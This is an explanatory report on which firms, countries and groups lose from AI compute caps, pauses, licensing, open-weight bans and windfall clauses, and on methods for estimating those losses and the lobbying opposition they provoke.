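# Who Loses from AI Risk Reduction: The Costs of Compute Caps, Pauses, Licensing, Open-Weight Bans and Windfall Clauses, and the Opposition They Provoke

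## Five proposals and what it means to lose from one

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) carries risks that range from cyberattacks and engineered pathogens to systems that people can no longer control. Researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed many ways to reduce those risks, nearly all of which would stop someone from doing something profitable or useful. Five proposals come up often: caps on computing power, a pause in development, licensing of developers, bans on downloadable models, and windfall clauses, which would share out extreme profits. Each would leave some people worse off, and some of those people have the means to block it.

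### The proposals

A compute cap limits the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, or that a firm or country may acquire. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. More FLOP has generally meant a more capable model, so a cap should delay systems too powerful to control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is low; they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than about $500,000 worth of AI chips (at 2025 prices) outside a monitored site. As of December 2026, no government caps training in this way. The closest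 existing policy is US export controls, which restrict the AI chips that China and some other countries can buy.

A pause halts or slows work on more capable models so that safety research can catch up. It overlaps with a compute cap, which an early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), treated as the means to a moratorium. But a cap alone leaves researchers free to get more out of the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. The treaty they propose therefore bans some research too. It would last until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), which could take decades. They concede that the political will does not exist yet, and no government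 has imposed a pause.

Licensing in the strict sense means that a developer needs approval before training or releasing a model. In the looser sense it also covers safety duties that a developer must meet without asking permission. Both aim to catch dangerous models and careless developers before harm occurs. The draft treaty includes strict licensing, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) offers a way to divide the looser kind into process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by making them register a model, and substantive rules, which limit what they may do with the model and usually cost them far more. Process rules are already law in several places, while requirements for advance approval are much rarer. The European Union's AI Act, passed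 in March 2024, obliges developers of the largest models to assess risks and report incidents, and South Korea passed its own act that December.

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A ban would stop developers from publishing the weights of capable models, or stop firms from using them. The worry is that nobody can recall a model once copies circulate, or keep users from stripping out its safeguards. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank that opposes such bans, lists measures that the Trump administration was weighing in mid-2026. One would put Chinese AI labs on a trade blacklist, so Americans would need a licence to access their technology. No general ban on open weights is in force.

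A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI firm to give away a share of its profits above a very high threshold, often put at around 1% of the world's economic output. It is meant to address the danger that AI makes a handful of owners enormously rich while other people lose their livelihoods, and it would not make models safer. No frontier developer (a firm that trains the most capable models of its time) is known to have signed one.

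### Who supplies whom

A restriction on one part of the AI industry costs companies in other parts money. NVIDIA and AMD design AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Data-centre operators buy the chips by the hundred thousand; the largest operators, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from these operators to train models. Application firms build products on the models, such as coding assistants or tools for reading medical scans, and sell them to users. Chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), so a limit on building data centres soon reduces chip designers' revenue.

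Many firms operate at several points in the AI supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace the links among about 9,700 organisations, and they stress how often a supplier in one relationship is a customer in another. Alphabet, for example, designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications. Because a rule can cost one part of such a company money while earning money for another, it helps to identify which business loses as well as which company.

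The layers also differ in how many firms share them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored each layer with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
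|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing leading-edge chips | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Losses upstream therefore fall on very few firms, several of them outside the United States. Akimitsu adds that a more expensive upstream input barely changes the price of the final product, because it makes up so little of the cost, and that the greater danger to buyers is losing the input altogether. This argument is persuasive for gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, but less so for finished AI chips, which make up a large share of a data centre's cost.

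### Worse off than what?

A loser is a person, firm, country or group that a proposal leaves worse off than it would have been otherwise. That baseline is easy to get wrong. In an invented example, a chip maker would sell $150 billion of chips next year without a cap but sells $120 billion with one. It has lost $30 billion in sales, even though it sold only $100 billion this year. The wrong baseline can also make a loss look too large. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed publicly to risk assessments of the kind that a law might demand. For a firm that would have run the tests anyway, the law adds paperwork but not the cost of the tests.

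Losses from regulation include added costs and forgone gains. Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, caused both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Frey and Presidente in which the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, so the firms were paying more to do the same business. Demirer and colleagues, cited in the same work, found that European firms also cut the data they stored by 26% relative to American ones. Whatever they might have made with that data is a forgone gain, which is much harder to price. If a pause delayed a drug by two years, the loss to a patient who needed it would also be hard to price, because nobody is billed for the delay.

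It also matters whether someone else receives what the loser gives up, which makes the loss a transfer. A windfall clause is almost purely a transfer from shareholders to other people, although investors who expect to hand over money may invest less in the first place. A ban on open-weight models would cause both transfers and losses that benefit nobody. American Action Forum reports an estimate that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, and that moving demand to open models could have saved users $24.8 billion in 2025. Under a ban, some of the extra spending would go to the sellers of closed models as profit. Some would pay for projects that cost more to run, and other projects would not happen at all; in both cases, users would lose and nobody would gain. Users had not yet made the $24.8 billion saving, so a ban would take it from them only if they would otherwise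 have switched to open models.

If nothing is done and the risk comes about, the people AI harms are losers too. Their loss is uncertain, and experts disagree enormously about its size. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think that estimating such probabilities is not meaningful at all. The same person can also both gain and lose. An NVIDIA shareholder would lose money under a compute cap but would also be a little less likely to die in a catastrophe. Counting the two separately is clearest, because people who may be better off overall still fight over the money.

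### Why a few losers can beat many winners

Even in a democracy, a proposal that helps most people and hurts a few often fails. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), starting from the fact that everyone in a group enjoys a political victory whether or not they helped to win it. Suppose that blocking a rule is worth $900 million to an industry of three equal firms and that the lobbying costs $10 million. Each firm stands to gain $300 million, so any one of them would pay for all the lobbying alone. If the same $900 million is spread over 90 million consumers, each has $10 at stake. No single donation will change the result, and those who don't donate get the $10 anyway if their side wins, so most will give nothing even if all 90 million agree. In general, a member of a group of n equals will act alone when V/n, its share of the total gain V, exceeds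 the cost C.

The lobbying records of Olson's day fitted his argument. Of 1,247 organisations in an index of lobbyists from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Large groups did organise when they could offer members something besides politics. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and its help in malpractice suits, and its lobbying power was a by-product. Consumers and taxpayers had no organisation offering such benefits, and Olson put them among the "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence.

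Two qualifications in the book matter for AI. Olson thought that single industries have outsized power over questions of special importance to them, but that business as a whole has no such advantage on broad national questions, and a pause on AI might well become one. He also allowed, in a footnote, that someone who expects an immense or infinite benefit could rationally contribute to a large group's cause, since even a minute share of that benefit would be worth the effort. He had utopian movements in mind and doubted that this was the best way to explain them, but it describes fairly well a volunteer who believes that human survival is at stake.

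Whether people can see a loss also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that costs in company accounts attract lobbying, while benefits that appear in nobody's accounts do not. A safer world is one such benefit. The gains that a patient forgoes while waiting for a drug don't appear in any accounts either, so some of a proposal's losers will be as silent as its winners.

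*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) argues that time favours the industry. An industry's political power depends on how many voters it and its suppliers employ, where those voters live, its public appeal, and its money. AI firms should gain in all these respects as they grow. But policymakers need to see the technology in use before they know what to regulate, and by then the industry may be strong enough to stop them.

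Olson's theory alone would predict that laws like the Clean Air Act never pass. The political scientist James Q. Wilson addressed this problem by considering costs and benefits separately. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he first explored the idea in *Political Organizations* and developed it in a 1980 volume on American regulators. The result is a four-cell table, which DeLong (1982) sets out in *Models of Regulation*, a review of that volume.

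| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics | Client politics |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics | Majoritarian politics |

In client politics, a small group quietly wins a favour at everyone else's expense, as with a tariff. In interest-group politics, two organised sides bargain, mostly out of public view. Majoritarian politics runs through elections and open debate. Most safety regulation falls under entrepreneurial politics, in which many people gain a little and a few firms lose a lot. Such rules pass when a politician or campaigner takes up the public's cause, usually helped by a disaster or scandal. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*, a set of university course notes on the typology, gives the American environmental laws of the late 1960s and early 1970s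 as an example. It describes how these victories tend to be brief, because the public loses interest and the affected industries win back the agencies.

Wilson did not think any single theory could explain regulation. As the legal scholar Peter Schuck objected, the table also doesn't help when nobody knows in advance who will lose. It is still a starting point, and the placements below are first guesses.

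| Proposal | Who bears the cost | Who gains | Likely politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Chip makers, hyperscalers, frontier developers, importing countries | Everyone exposed to the risk | Entrepreneurial |
| Pause | Frontier developers and their investors; users waiting for better products | Everyone exposed to the risk | Entrepreneurial, partly majoritarian |
| Licensing | Developers, perhaps small ones most | The public; large developers, if it keeps rivals out | Entrepreneurial, could turn into client |
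| Open-weight ban | Publishers of open models and the firms and researchers who use them | The public; sellers of closed models | Interest-group |
| Windfall clause | Shareholders and staff of a few firms | Whoever receives the money | Entrepreneurial |

The losers from licensing are the hardest to identify. The GDPR hit small firms hardest, and the market for web technology became more concentrated after it took effect, which is consistent with large firms being able to afford compliance when small ones could not. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would also give lawyers, doctors and other professions a place to lobby for rules that protect their work, such as a requirement that a licensed human review an AI system's output. The AI industry itself is divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a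 group that favours regulation, as Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports, while a rival group, Leading the Future, has raised millions to oppose it. With organised money on both sides, a licensing bill may look more like bargaining between interest groups than a fight between the public and an industry.

Opponents of restrictions on open-weight models have already organised, in the way Olson would have expected. American Action Forum notes that more than 20 companies signed a letter against "premature restrictions". The windfall clause fits the table least well because firms adopt it voluntarily, so those who would lose from it can decline to sign without having to lobby anyone.

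## How to trace who pays and estimate how much

Turning a first guess about who loses into an estimate takes seven steps. The analyst writes the proposal down precisely, chooses a baseline, lists everyone the proposal could affect, traces who ends up bearing the loss, estimates its size, compares what the losers say with what they do, and checks whether their opposition changed the outcome. The example here is an invented bill in an invented country, with made-up figures.

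### Steps 1 and 2: the proposal and the baseline

Nobody can estimate the cost of "license frontier AI" without knowing the threshold, territory, start date, duration, exemptions and means of enforcement. Suppose a licensing bill applies from the start of 2028 to the end of 2030. Anyone who uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model in the country needs a licence first. Every AI chip sold there must carry a $3,000 tracking device. Universities are exempt. Inspectors visit data centres twice a year, and an offender can be fined 5% of its annual revenue.

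Changing any of these details changes who loses. At 10^25 FLOP the bill might cover twelve developers, and at 10^26 only three. Because it applies to training inside the country, a developer can train abroad and sell the model at home. A bill that covered sales would bind foreign developers too, and domestic ones would lose fewer customers to them. The start date matters because buyers can stock up on chips in 2027, which makes 2028 look worse than it is. Without inspections, only honest firms bear the cost of complying. When legislators amend the bill, the analyst has to start again, since the old cost estimate may not apply to the new version.

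The best evidence for a baseline predates the proposal. If a chip maker told investors in 2026 that it expected to sell 100,000 chips in the country in 2028, that forecast is more credible than one it prepares for a hearing on the bill. The baseline should include whatever other laws already require. If an existing law makes developers report serious incidents, the cost of that reporting should not be counted as a cost of the proposal. The baseline should also stay within physical limits, such as how many chips the factories can make and how much electricity the grid can deliver. Even a careful baseline is a guess, so it helps to run the whole calculation with a low baseline and a high one.

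A firm's loss is then the difference between its profit in the baseline and its profit under the bill, added up over the years:

Loss = sum over years t of (B_t − P_t) / (1 + r)^t

B_t is baseline profit in year t, P_t is profit under the bill, and r is the discount rate, which accounts for a dollar next year being worth less than a dollar today. If the bill costs a firm $100 million of profit a year for three years and the discount rate is 10%, the loss is about $249 million in today's dollars.

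The same formula shows how much less a delay costs a firm than a ban. Suppose a pause makes $1 billion of profit arrive two years late. At a 10% annual discount rate, the delayed profit is worth $826 million today, so the firm loses $174 million. It loses more if a rival takes its customers in the meantime, and possibly the full $1 billion if the product is obsolete by then.

### Step 3: everyone the bill could touch

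The list starts with those who have a legal duty, then traces money from them to others. Most groups include some members who would gain.

| Group | Who could lose | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Legally bound | Developers above the threshold; sellers of chips | A licensed developer whose customers value the licence |
| Suppliers | Chip factories, builders of data centres, power companies | The maker of the tracking device |
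| Customers | Firms that rent computing power; users of AI products | Users whom a faulty model would have harmed |
| Investors | Shareholders of the firms above | Shareholders of exempt firms |
| Staff | Engineers whose projects stop; employees paid in shares | Compliance officers and auditors |
| Rivals | Exporters of chips to the country | Foreign developers; domestic ones below the threshold |

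The list of who pays could go on indefinitely, because every supplier has suppliers. It makes sense to stop following a branch when the largest plausible loss on it is smaller than the uncertainty in the main figures. If the chip makers' loss could be anywhere between $50 million and $150 million, a caterer's $200,000 loss is too small to affect the estimate. It may still matter politically if the caterer employs much of a town.

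### Step 4: who ends up paying

The bill makes chip sellers pay for the tracking device, but they can raise their prices. How far depends on how buyers and sellers respond to price, which economists measure with elasticities. A demand elasticity of −1 means that buyers take 1% fewer chips when the price rises by 1%, and a supply elasticity of 2 means that sellers offer 2% more. In a competitive market, where no single firm can set the price, the result is

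buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)

where "absolute" means ignoring the minus sign. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, derive it in a few lines. Let p be the price that buyers pay and t the cost of the device, so that sellers keep p − t. The market clears when the quantity demanded at p equals the quantity supplied at p − t, or D(p) = S(p − t). Differentiating both sides with respect to t gives dp/dt = S′/(S′ − D′), and writing the slopes as elasticities gives the formula.

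With a supply elasticity of 2 and an absolute demand elasticity of 1, buyers bear 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, of the cost. If a chip cost $30,000 before the bill, buyers now pay about $32,000, and sellers keep about $29,000 after paying for the device. Supply and demand still match at these prices. Buyers face a price 6.7% higher and take 6.7% fewer chips, while sellers receive 3.3% less and, with an elasticity of 2, offer 6.7% fewer. In general, the ratio of the two burdens is the inverse of the ratio of elasticities (Eisenhauer, 2022, *Price Elasticity, Tax Incidence, and Sales Volume*), so the side that responds less to price bears more of the cost.

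Whom the law names doesn't change who bears the cost. If the bill told buyers to install the device instead, they would offer $29,000 for a bare chip and spend $3,000 on the device, so buyers and sellers would each bear the same share of the cost as before. Whether a charge is levied on chip makers or on data centres may therefore matter much less than it seems, at least once prices have adjusted.

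Elasticities depend on how much territory the charge covers and how long buyers and sellers have to adjust. If a small country imposes the charge alone, chip makers can sell elsewhere, so supply to that country is very elastic. With a supply elasticity of 8 and a demand elasticity of 1, its buyers would bear eight ninths of the cost. If every country imposed the charge at once, chip makers would have no other market, and their factories take years to build. Supply would hardly respond to price at first, so chip makers would bear almost all of the cost.

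#### Market power, supply chains and caps

The market for AI chips is not competitive. Weyl and Fabinger show that when a seller can set its own price, it loses the full amount of a small charge and its customers bear a further loss. Suppose a chip maker with no close rivals could sell 100,000 chips at a price of zero and one fewer for each dollar it charges, and each chip costs $20,000 to make. Its profit is highest when it charges $60,000 and sells 40,000 chips. If the device adds $3,000 to the cost of each chip, the most profitable price rises by half that amount, to $61,500. The maker's profit falls by about $118 million and its customers lose about $59 million, although the devices cost only about $116 million. The additional loss comes from chips the maker no longer sells, each of which was worth more to a buyer than it cost to make.

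Exactly half the cost is passed on in this example because demand is a straight line. According to RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's competition regulator, pass-through rates vary widely even among monopolies and can exceed 100%. A cost that hits a whole industry can even raise its profits if demand has an unusual enough shape. Measurements of pass-through are scarce, so an analyst without data from the relevant market should try several rates, perhaps 30%, 60% and 100%, and see whether the list of losers changes.

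RBB Economics also separates industry-wide costs from costs that fall on one firm. If only one firm has to pay for tracking devices, it can pass on little of the cost, and none in a perfectly competitive market, because its customers can buy from someone else. So a domestic licensing rule may hurt domestic developers more than you would expect from its cost per model.

Further down the chain, pass-through rates multiply. In the competitive example, the chip's price rises by $2,000. If a data-centre operator passes on 60% of that, the application firm that rents the chip pays $1,200 more. If the application firm passes on half of its increase, its users pay $600 more. The $3,000 is then split between the chip maker ($1,000), the operator ($800), the application firm ($600) and the users ($600). The figures will differ for a company that makes chips for its own data centres, because it has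 one fewer stage at which to add a profit margin.

The formula describes only small changes. For larger ones, such as abolishing a market, Weyl and Fabinger model a charge so high that all trade stops, and find that the side that gained more from the market loses more. Estimating who would lose more from a ban on open-weight models therefore requires estimating how much users and publishers each gain from those models today.

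A cap on quantity needs separate treatment because it can make sellers richer, and who gets the permits to sell can matter more than the size of the cap. Suppose that instead of requiring devices, the government limits sales to 93,300 chips, the number sold under the device requirement in the competitive example, and gives the permits to sellers. Buyers still bid the price up to $32,000, but now sellers keep all of it. They collect about $187 million more on the chips they sell and give up only a few million dollars of profit on the ones they don't. If the government auctions the permits instead, it takes that gain and part of the sellers' original profit. If it gives the permits to buyers, the sellers' price falls to $29,000 and the buyers who hold permits benefit.

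#### Fixed costs

A licence costs each developer in the example $5 million a year, however many customers it has. A firm sets its price by comparing the revenue from one more customer with the cost of serving that customer, and the licence fee changes neither. In the short run, the firm therefore pays the fee out of profit. Compass Lexecon (2022), an economics consultancy, cites European Commission guidance that firms are less likely to pass fixed costs on to customers, at least at first.

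In the long run they may. If the fee drives some developers out or keeps new ones from starting, those that remain face less competition and can charge more. The fee is 10% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 million a year and 0.05% for one that takes in $10 billion, so the developers that leave would be small ones.

Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the share of wages spent on compliance peaks at workplaces with around 500 employees. *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that mid-sized firms bear a burden 47% greater than the smallest firms and 18% greater than the largest. It lists three possible causes: fixed costs, tiered rules, and uneven enforcement. Fixed costs explain why the burden falls as a firm becomes large, and exemptions and lax enforcement could explain why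 it is lighter for the smallest. So a threshold that exempts startups may move the heaviest burden to the firms just above it.

### Step 5: sizing the loss

Five methods are in common use, and which of them is possible depends mostly on the data.

**Compliance accounting** adds up what a firm must do to obey:

annual cost = staff time × wages + outside fees + equipment − what the firm would have spent anyway

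In the example, a developer hires 18 people at $250,000 each ($4.5 million) and pays auditors $1.5 million. It already spends $1 million on tests that the licence requires, so the licensing bill adds $5 million a year to its costs. To calculate this, the analyst needs the text of the rule, wages, and a realistic estimate of the hours, preferably from firms that already follow a similar rule.

Trebbi and Zhang instead used data on occupations and their tasks to estimate the share of the wage bill in American workplaces that goes to people doing compliance work. The average was 1.34%, which is a useful check on estimates for a single rule. If the developer's wage bill is $450 million, its 18 new staff would account for 1% of it, a heavy burden for one law.

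This kind of accounting captures payroll costs well but misses products that nobody builds and months spent waiting for approval. In a 2023 brief on the same research, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic add that their measure leaves out work done by outside lawyers and accountants. In industry surveys, that work makes up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, though a startup with no legal department would presumably spend a larger share on it.

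**Company filings** are the easiest source when they exist. Listed companies have to tell investors about large losses and can be sued for misleading them. The analyst notes the filing's date, the period the figure covers, and whether it is revenue, profit or an inventory write-down, then subtracts whatever the company recovered later. If a chip maker writes off $400 million of chips built for a market that has closed, then sells some of them elsewhere for $150 million the next year, it has lost $250 million.

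A filing can show that a loss occurred and roughly how large the company thought it was. It can't show what the company would have earned in the baseline unless the company discloses that, and it leaves out customers' losses. Lawyers write the risk-factor pages to cover everything that might go wrong, so listing a risk there is not a forecast that it will happen. Private developers may publish no accounts.

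**An event study** infers the loss from share prices. If investors learn of a rule that will reduce a firm's profits, the shares should fall at once by about the value of the lost profits. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard method. The abnormal return is the part of the day's movement that the wider market does not explain:

AR = R − (α + β × R_m)

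R is the return on the share and R_m the return on the market. The constants α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market, and the analyst estimates them from an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the news. If a firm listed too recently to have this history, MacKinlay allows a cruder version, AR = R − R_m, as a last resort.

Say a chip maker worth $200 billion falls by 4.5% on the day the government announces the bill, while the market falls by 1%. With α = 0 and β = 1.5, the expected return was −1.5%, so the abnormal return is −3%, or a loss of $6 billion. This estimate is imprecise because shares also move for other reasons. If the firm's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% on an ordinary day, the 95% range runs from about −7% to +1%, so the bill may have had no effect.

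Averaging over many firms reduces the noise. In MacKinlay's calculations, with 50 firms whose abnormal returns have a daily standard deviation of 4%, a test detects a 1% effect 94% of the time with daily data, 35% with weekly data and 12% with monthly data. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) also recommends keeping the event window as short as possible and dating the event from when the market first learns of it. The method is harder to apply to AI policy because few of the affected firms are listed, and the same news hits them all on the same day, so their returns are not independent and averaging helps less.

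The larger difficulty is that investors see laws coming. MacKinlay describes how legislators debate a rule for months, so prices absorb the loss gradually as the rule becomes more likely. He cites a study of merger regulations by Schipper and Thompson, who looked for the dates on which the chances of passage changed and still found mostly insignificant results. For any one day, roughly,

abnormal return = change in the probability of the rule × loss if the rule takes effect

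If the announcement raised the bill's chances from 20% to 50%, a 3% fall in share prices implies a loss of 10% if the bill passes. If it raised them by only 10 points, the same fall implies a loss of 30%. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, although betting markets sometimes give an indication. The same difficulty applies to the fall in AI share prices in September 2026. Share prices can also reflect other events, such as an accident the day before a government announces a bill.

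**The cost of replacing a lost input** suits customers better than producers. If a rule takes away something that a firm uses, then

loss = (price of the substitute − price of the original) × quantity + cost of switching + value of any lost quality

A hypothetical firm spends $500,000 a year running an open-weight model. After a ban, it would pay $1.4 million a year for a closed model and $300,000 once to rebuild its software, so it would lose $1.2 million in the first year. Calculating this loss requires prices, usage figures, and an engineer's estimate of the rebuilding work.

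The result is an upper limit on the firm's loss, because the firm can drop the product instead of paying for the substitute. Suppose the product brings in $800,000 a year before the cost of the model, and the firm was making $300,000 a year from it. If the substitute would cost more than $800,000 a year under the ban, the firm does better to drop the product, and it loses $300,000 a year. But replacement cost can underestimate a whole industry's loss, since a rush of customers may drive up the price of the substitute. Some inputs have no substitute at any price, such as a model that a hospital can run without sending patients' records to anyone else.

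**A forecasting model** is the only option for losses that have not happened yet and would not appear in any company's accounts. The analyst forecasts outcomes with and without the proposal, then calculates the difference using the formula from step 2. Suppose that AI will lead to a drug that saves 4,000 years of life annually, and that a pause could delay it by a year. If the pause is certain to cause the delay, the loss is 4,000 years of life. If there is only a 10% chance that AI, rather than clinical trials, is holding up the drug, the expected loss is 400.

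The results of these models depend heavily on such assumptions, which makes the models easy to abuse and hard to check. An honest modeler publishes the inputs, varies them one at a time, and reports the range of results. When a single assumption changes the estimate tenfold, as it does here, the main finding is how much the estimate depends on that assumption.

Using both methods is worthwhile where possible. If compliance accounting gives a cost of $5 million a year and an event study of the share price gives a loss of $6 billion, either investors expect lost sales that the accounting left out, or the price moved partly or wholly for some other reason.

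### Step 6: what the losers say and what they do

People who oppose a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost, and their behaviour offers a rough check. A firm that wants to protect its profits should be willing to spend up to

reduction in the chance that the rule passes × loss if it passes

Suppose a developer says a bill would cost it $500 million. If lobbying would make the bill 2 percentage points less likely to pass, that lobbying is worth up to $10 million to the developer. If it spends only $200,000, the stated loss looks doubtful.

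If a firm spends little or nothing on lobbying against a bill, that doesn't prove it has little to lose. The firm may think the bill will fail anyway or that lobbying is useless, or it may be leaving the work to others, as Olson's theory predicts. Public lobbying records also tend to give one total for many issues, so the amount spent on a particular bill is often uncertain. Heavy spending doesn't prove a heavy loss either. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, notes that associations sometimes lobby to attract or satisfy members. A firm may also be lobbying to reshape the rule so that it hurts a competitor.

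An action is better evidence of what a firm expects to lose when the firm has to commit more to take it. Signing an open letter takes almost no effort, so a hundred signatures show that opposition is broad but are weak evidence of how much each signatory would lose. Threats to relocate are also weak evidence until a firm signs a lease or moves its staff. If a company warns that a bill would end investment in the country and then breaks ground on a ten-year data centre there, the data centre is better evidence than the warning. It also helps to compare what a company tells legislators with what it tells shareholders in the same month. If it calls a bill ruinous in a hearing but "manageable" on an earnings call, the hearing testimony is probably exaggerated.

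### Step 7: whether the opposition mattered

Groups that lose from a proposal often oppose it, and proposals often fail, so a failure that follows opposition does not prove that the opposition caused it. The opposition mattered if the outcome would have been different without it. Evidence for this comes from a dated record of each draft of the bill, each letter, meeting and amendment, and the reasons officials gave. Much of this record is public for bills such as SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

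Suppose the invented bill starts in February with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, an industry association asks for 10^27 in March, and the committee settles on 10^26 in May. Dür describes two main ways to judge how much influence the association had.

One method, which political scientists call preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with what it got. The association began a factor of 100 away from its goal and ended a factor of 10 away, so on a scale of powers of ten it got half of what it asked for. This measure works even when all the lobbying happens in private, but it counts any change that suits the association as the association's influence, whatever caused it, and Dür thinks it tends to overstate influence.

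The other method, process-tracing, reconstructs the steps from the group's request to the decision, such as whether the association met the committee's members and whether the amendment copied its wording. Researchers rarely find evidence for every step, so this method tends to understate influence. Dür suggests combining the two. A third method is to survey lobbyists and observers about who was influential, which is quick but measures reputation rather than influence. Dür found that campaign groups and business lobbyists working on European trade policy each complained of the other's power.

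Then come the rival explanations. Perhaps the regulator's engineers reported in April that they could inspect three developers but not twelve. The committee might have raised the threshold for that reason alone. Several details would help to decide between the two accounts:

- If a draft of the amendment was circulating before the association's letter arrived, the letter did not cause it.
- If the committee changed the clauses that the association attacked and left alone equally impractical ones that it ignored, the association probably mattered.
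- If a neighbouring country with no AI industry made the same change, the engineers' explanation gains ground.

What officials say is some evidence of why they made a decision, especially if they said it beforehand and it was embarrassing to admit. But officials like to deny that anyone influenced them, and lobbyists like to tell their members that they influenced officials. A minister who vetoes a bill and cites its costs to startups may have been persuaded by the startups, or may have cited them because they were a more sympathetic reason than pressure from a donor.

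A lobby can also have influence when a rule stays the same. If safety campaigners had asked for 10^24 in March and the threshold had stayed at 10^25, the association would seem to have achieved nothing, though it might have prevented a stricter rule. Dür gives a real case in which an oil companies' forum helped stop the EU from setting up a compensation fund for oil spills. The original study concluded that the forum had little influence because it affected only technical questions, but Dür disagrees because the forum got what it wanted.

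The hardest proposals to detect are those that no one introduces because everyone knows who would fight them. Dür thinks the European Commission probably anticipates farmers' reactions in this way when it drafts agricultural reforms. According to *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), which draws on a survey of interest groups in eight European polities, researchers know little about how often groups get their way without lobbying. A record that shows little lobbying is therefore weak evidence that the losers were powerless.

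A group's money is a poor guide to its influence. Dür cites an American project that followed 98 policy issues and found that a group's financial resources did little to predict its success, and that business did only slightly better than other groups. Money may still help, since rich groups may attract rich opponents who offset their advantage. But showing that those who lose from a policy outspent its beneficiaries is not enough to show that they prevailed because of it.

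### Common errors

The most common error is to count the same loss twice. If the bill will cost a chip maker $249 million in profit over three years, its shares should fall by about $249 million. Adding the two figures gives nearly $500 million. Double counting also happens along the supply chain. When a data-centre operator cancels a $900 million order, the chip maker loses $900 million in revenue and its memory supplier perhaps $200 million, but the $200 million was already part of the $900 million. A total is suspect if it mixes revenue, profit and market value, or if it exceeds everything the final customers spend. Adding up lost profits and wages, each counted once, avoids the problem.

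A related error is to treat transfers as net losses. Under the cap on chip sales described in step 4, buyers pay about $187 million more, and sellers receive it. The country as a whole loses only about $10 million, which is what buyers and sellers would have gained from the 6,700 chips that go unsold. A sign of this error is an estimate of the harm "to the economy" that lists higher prices without identifying who receives the extra money.

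Equitable Growth (2023), an American research organisation, objects that official analyses can also hide real harm by calling it a "transfer". Its example is a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food aid, in which billions of dollars in cuts appeared only as a transfer from recipients to the government, even though they would have left families with less to spend on food. The $187 million is also far more useful than the $10 million for predicting opposition. It is best to list each group's losses in one column and the loss to society as a whole in another.

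An interested party's worst-case figure is easy to spot. It is worded with "up to", "could" or "at risk", has no probability attached, and traces back to a trade association or a firm with money at stake. Campaigners for a rule are just as selective when they quote the lowest estimate of its cost. Such numbers can still be useful as one end of a range if the reader is told whose they are.

Finally, a baseline that assumes unlimited growth can make any restriction look catastrophic. Suppose a developer's revenue tripled in a year, from $2 billion to $6 billion. If it tripled every year for five more years, it would reach about $1.46 trillion, and a rule that cut it by 10% would cost $146 billion in the fifth year. If revenue instead levelled off at $40 billion, the same rule would cost $4 billion a year. A sign of this problem is that almost all of the estimated loss falls in the last years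 of the forecast. A simple check is to ask who the customers would be and whether they have that much to spend.

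## Caps on chip sales: chip makers and importing countries

The US export controls on AI chips, in place since October 2022, are the best-measured cap on computing power by country because Nvidia, the company that has lost the most from them, publishes quarterly accounts.

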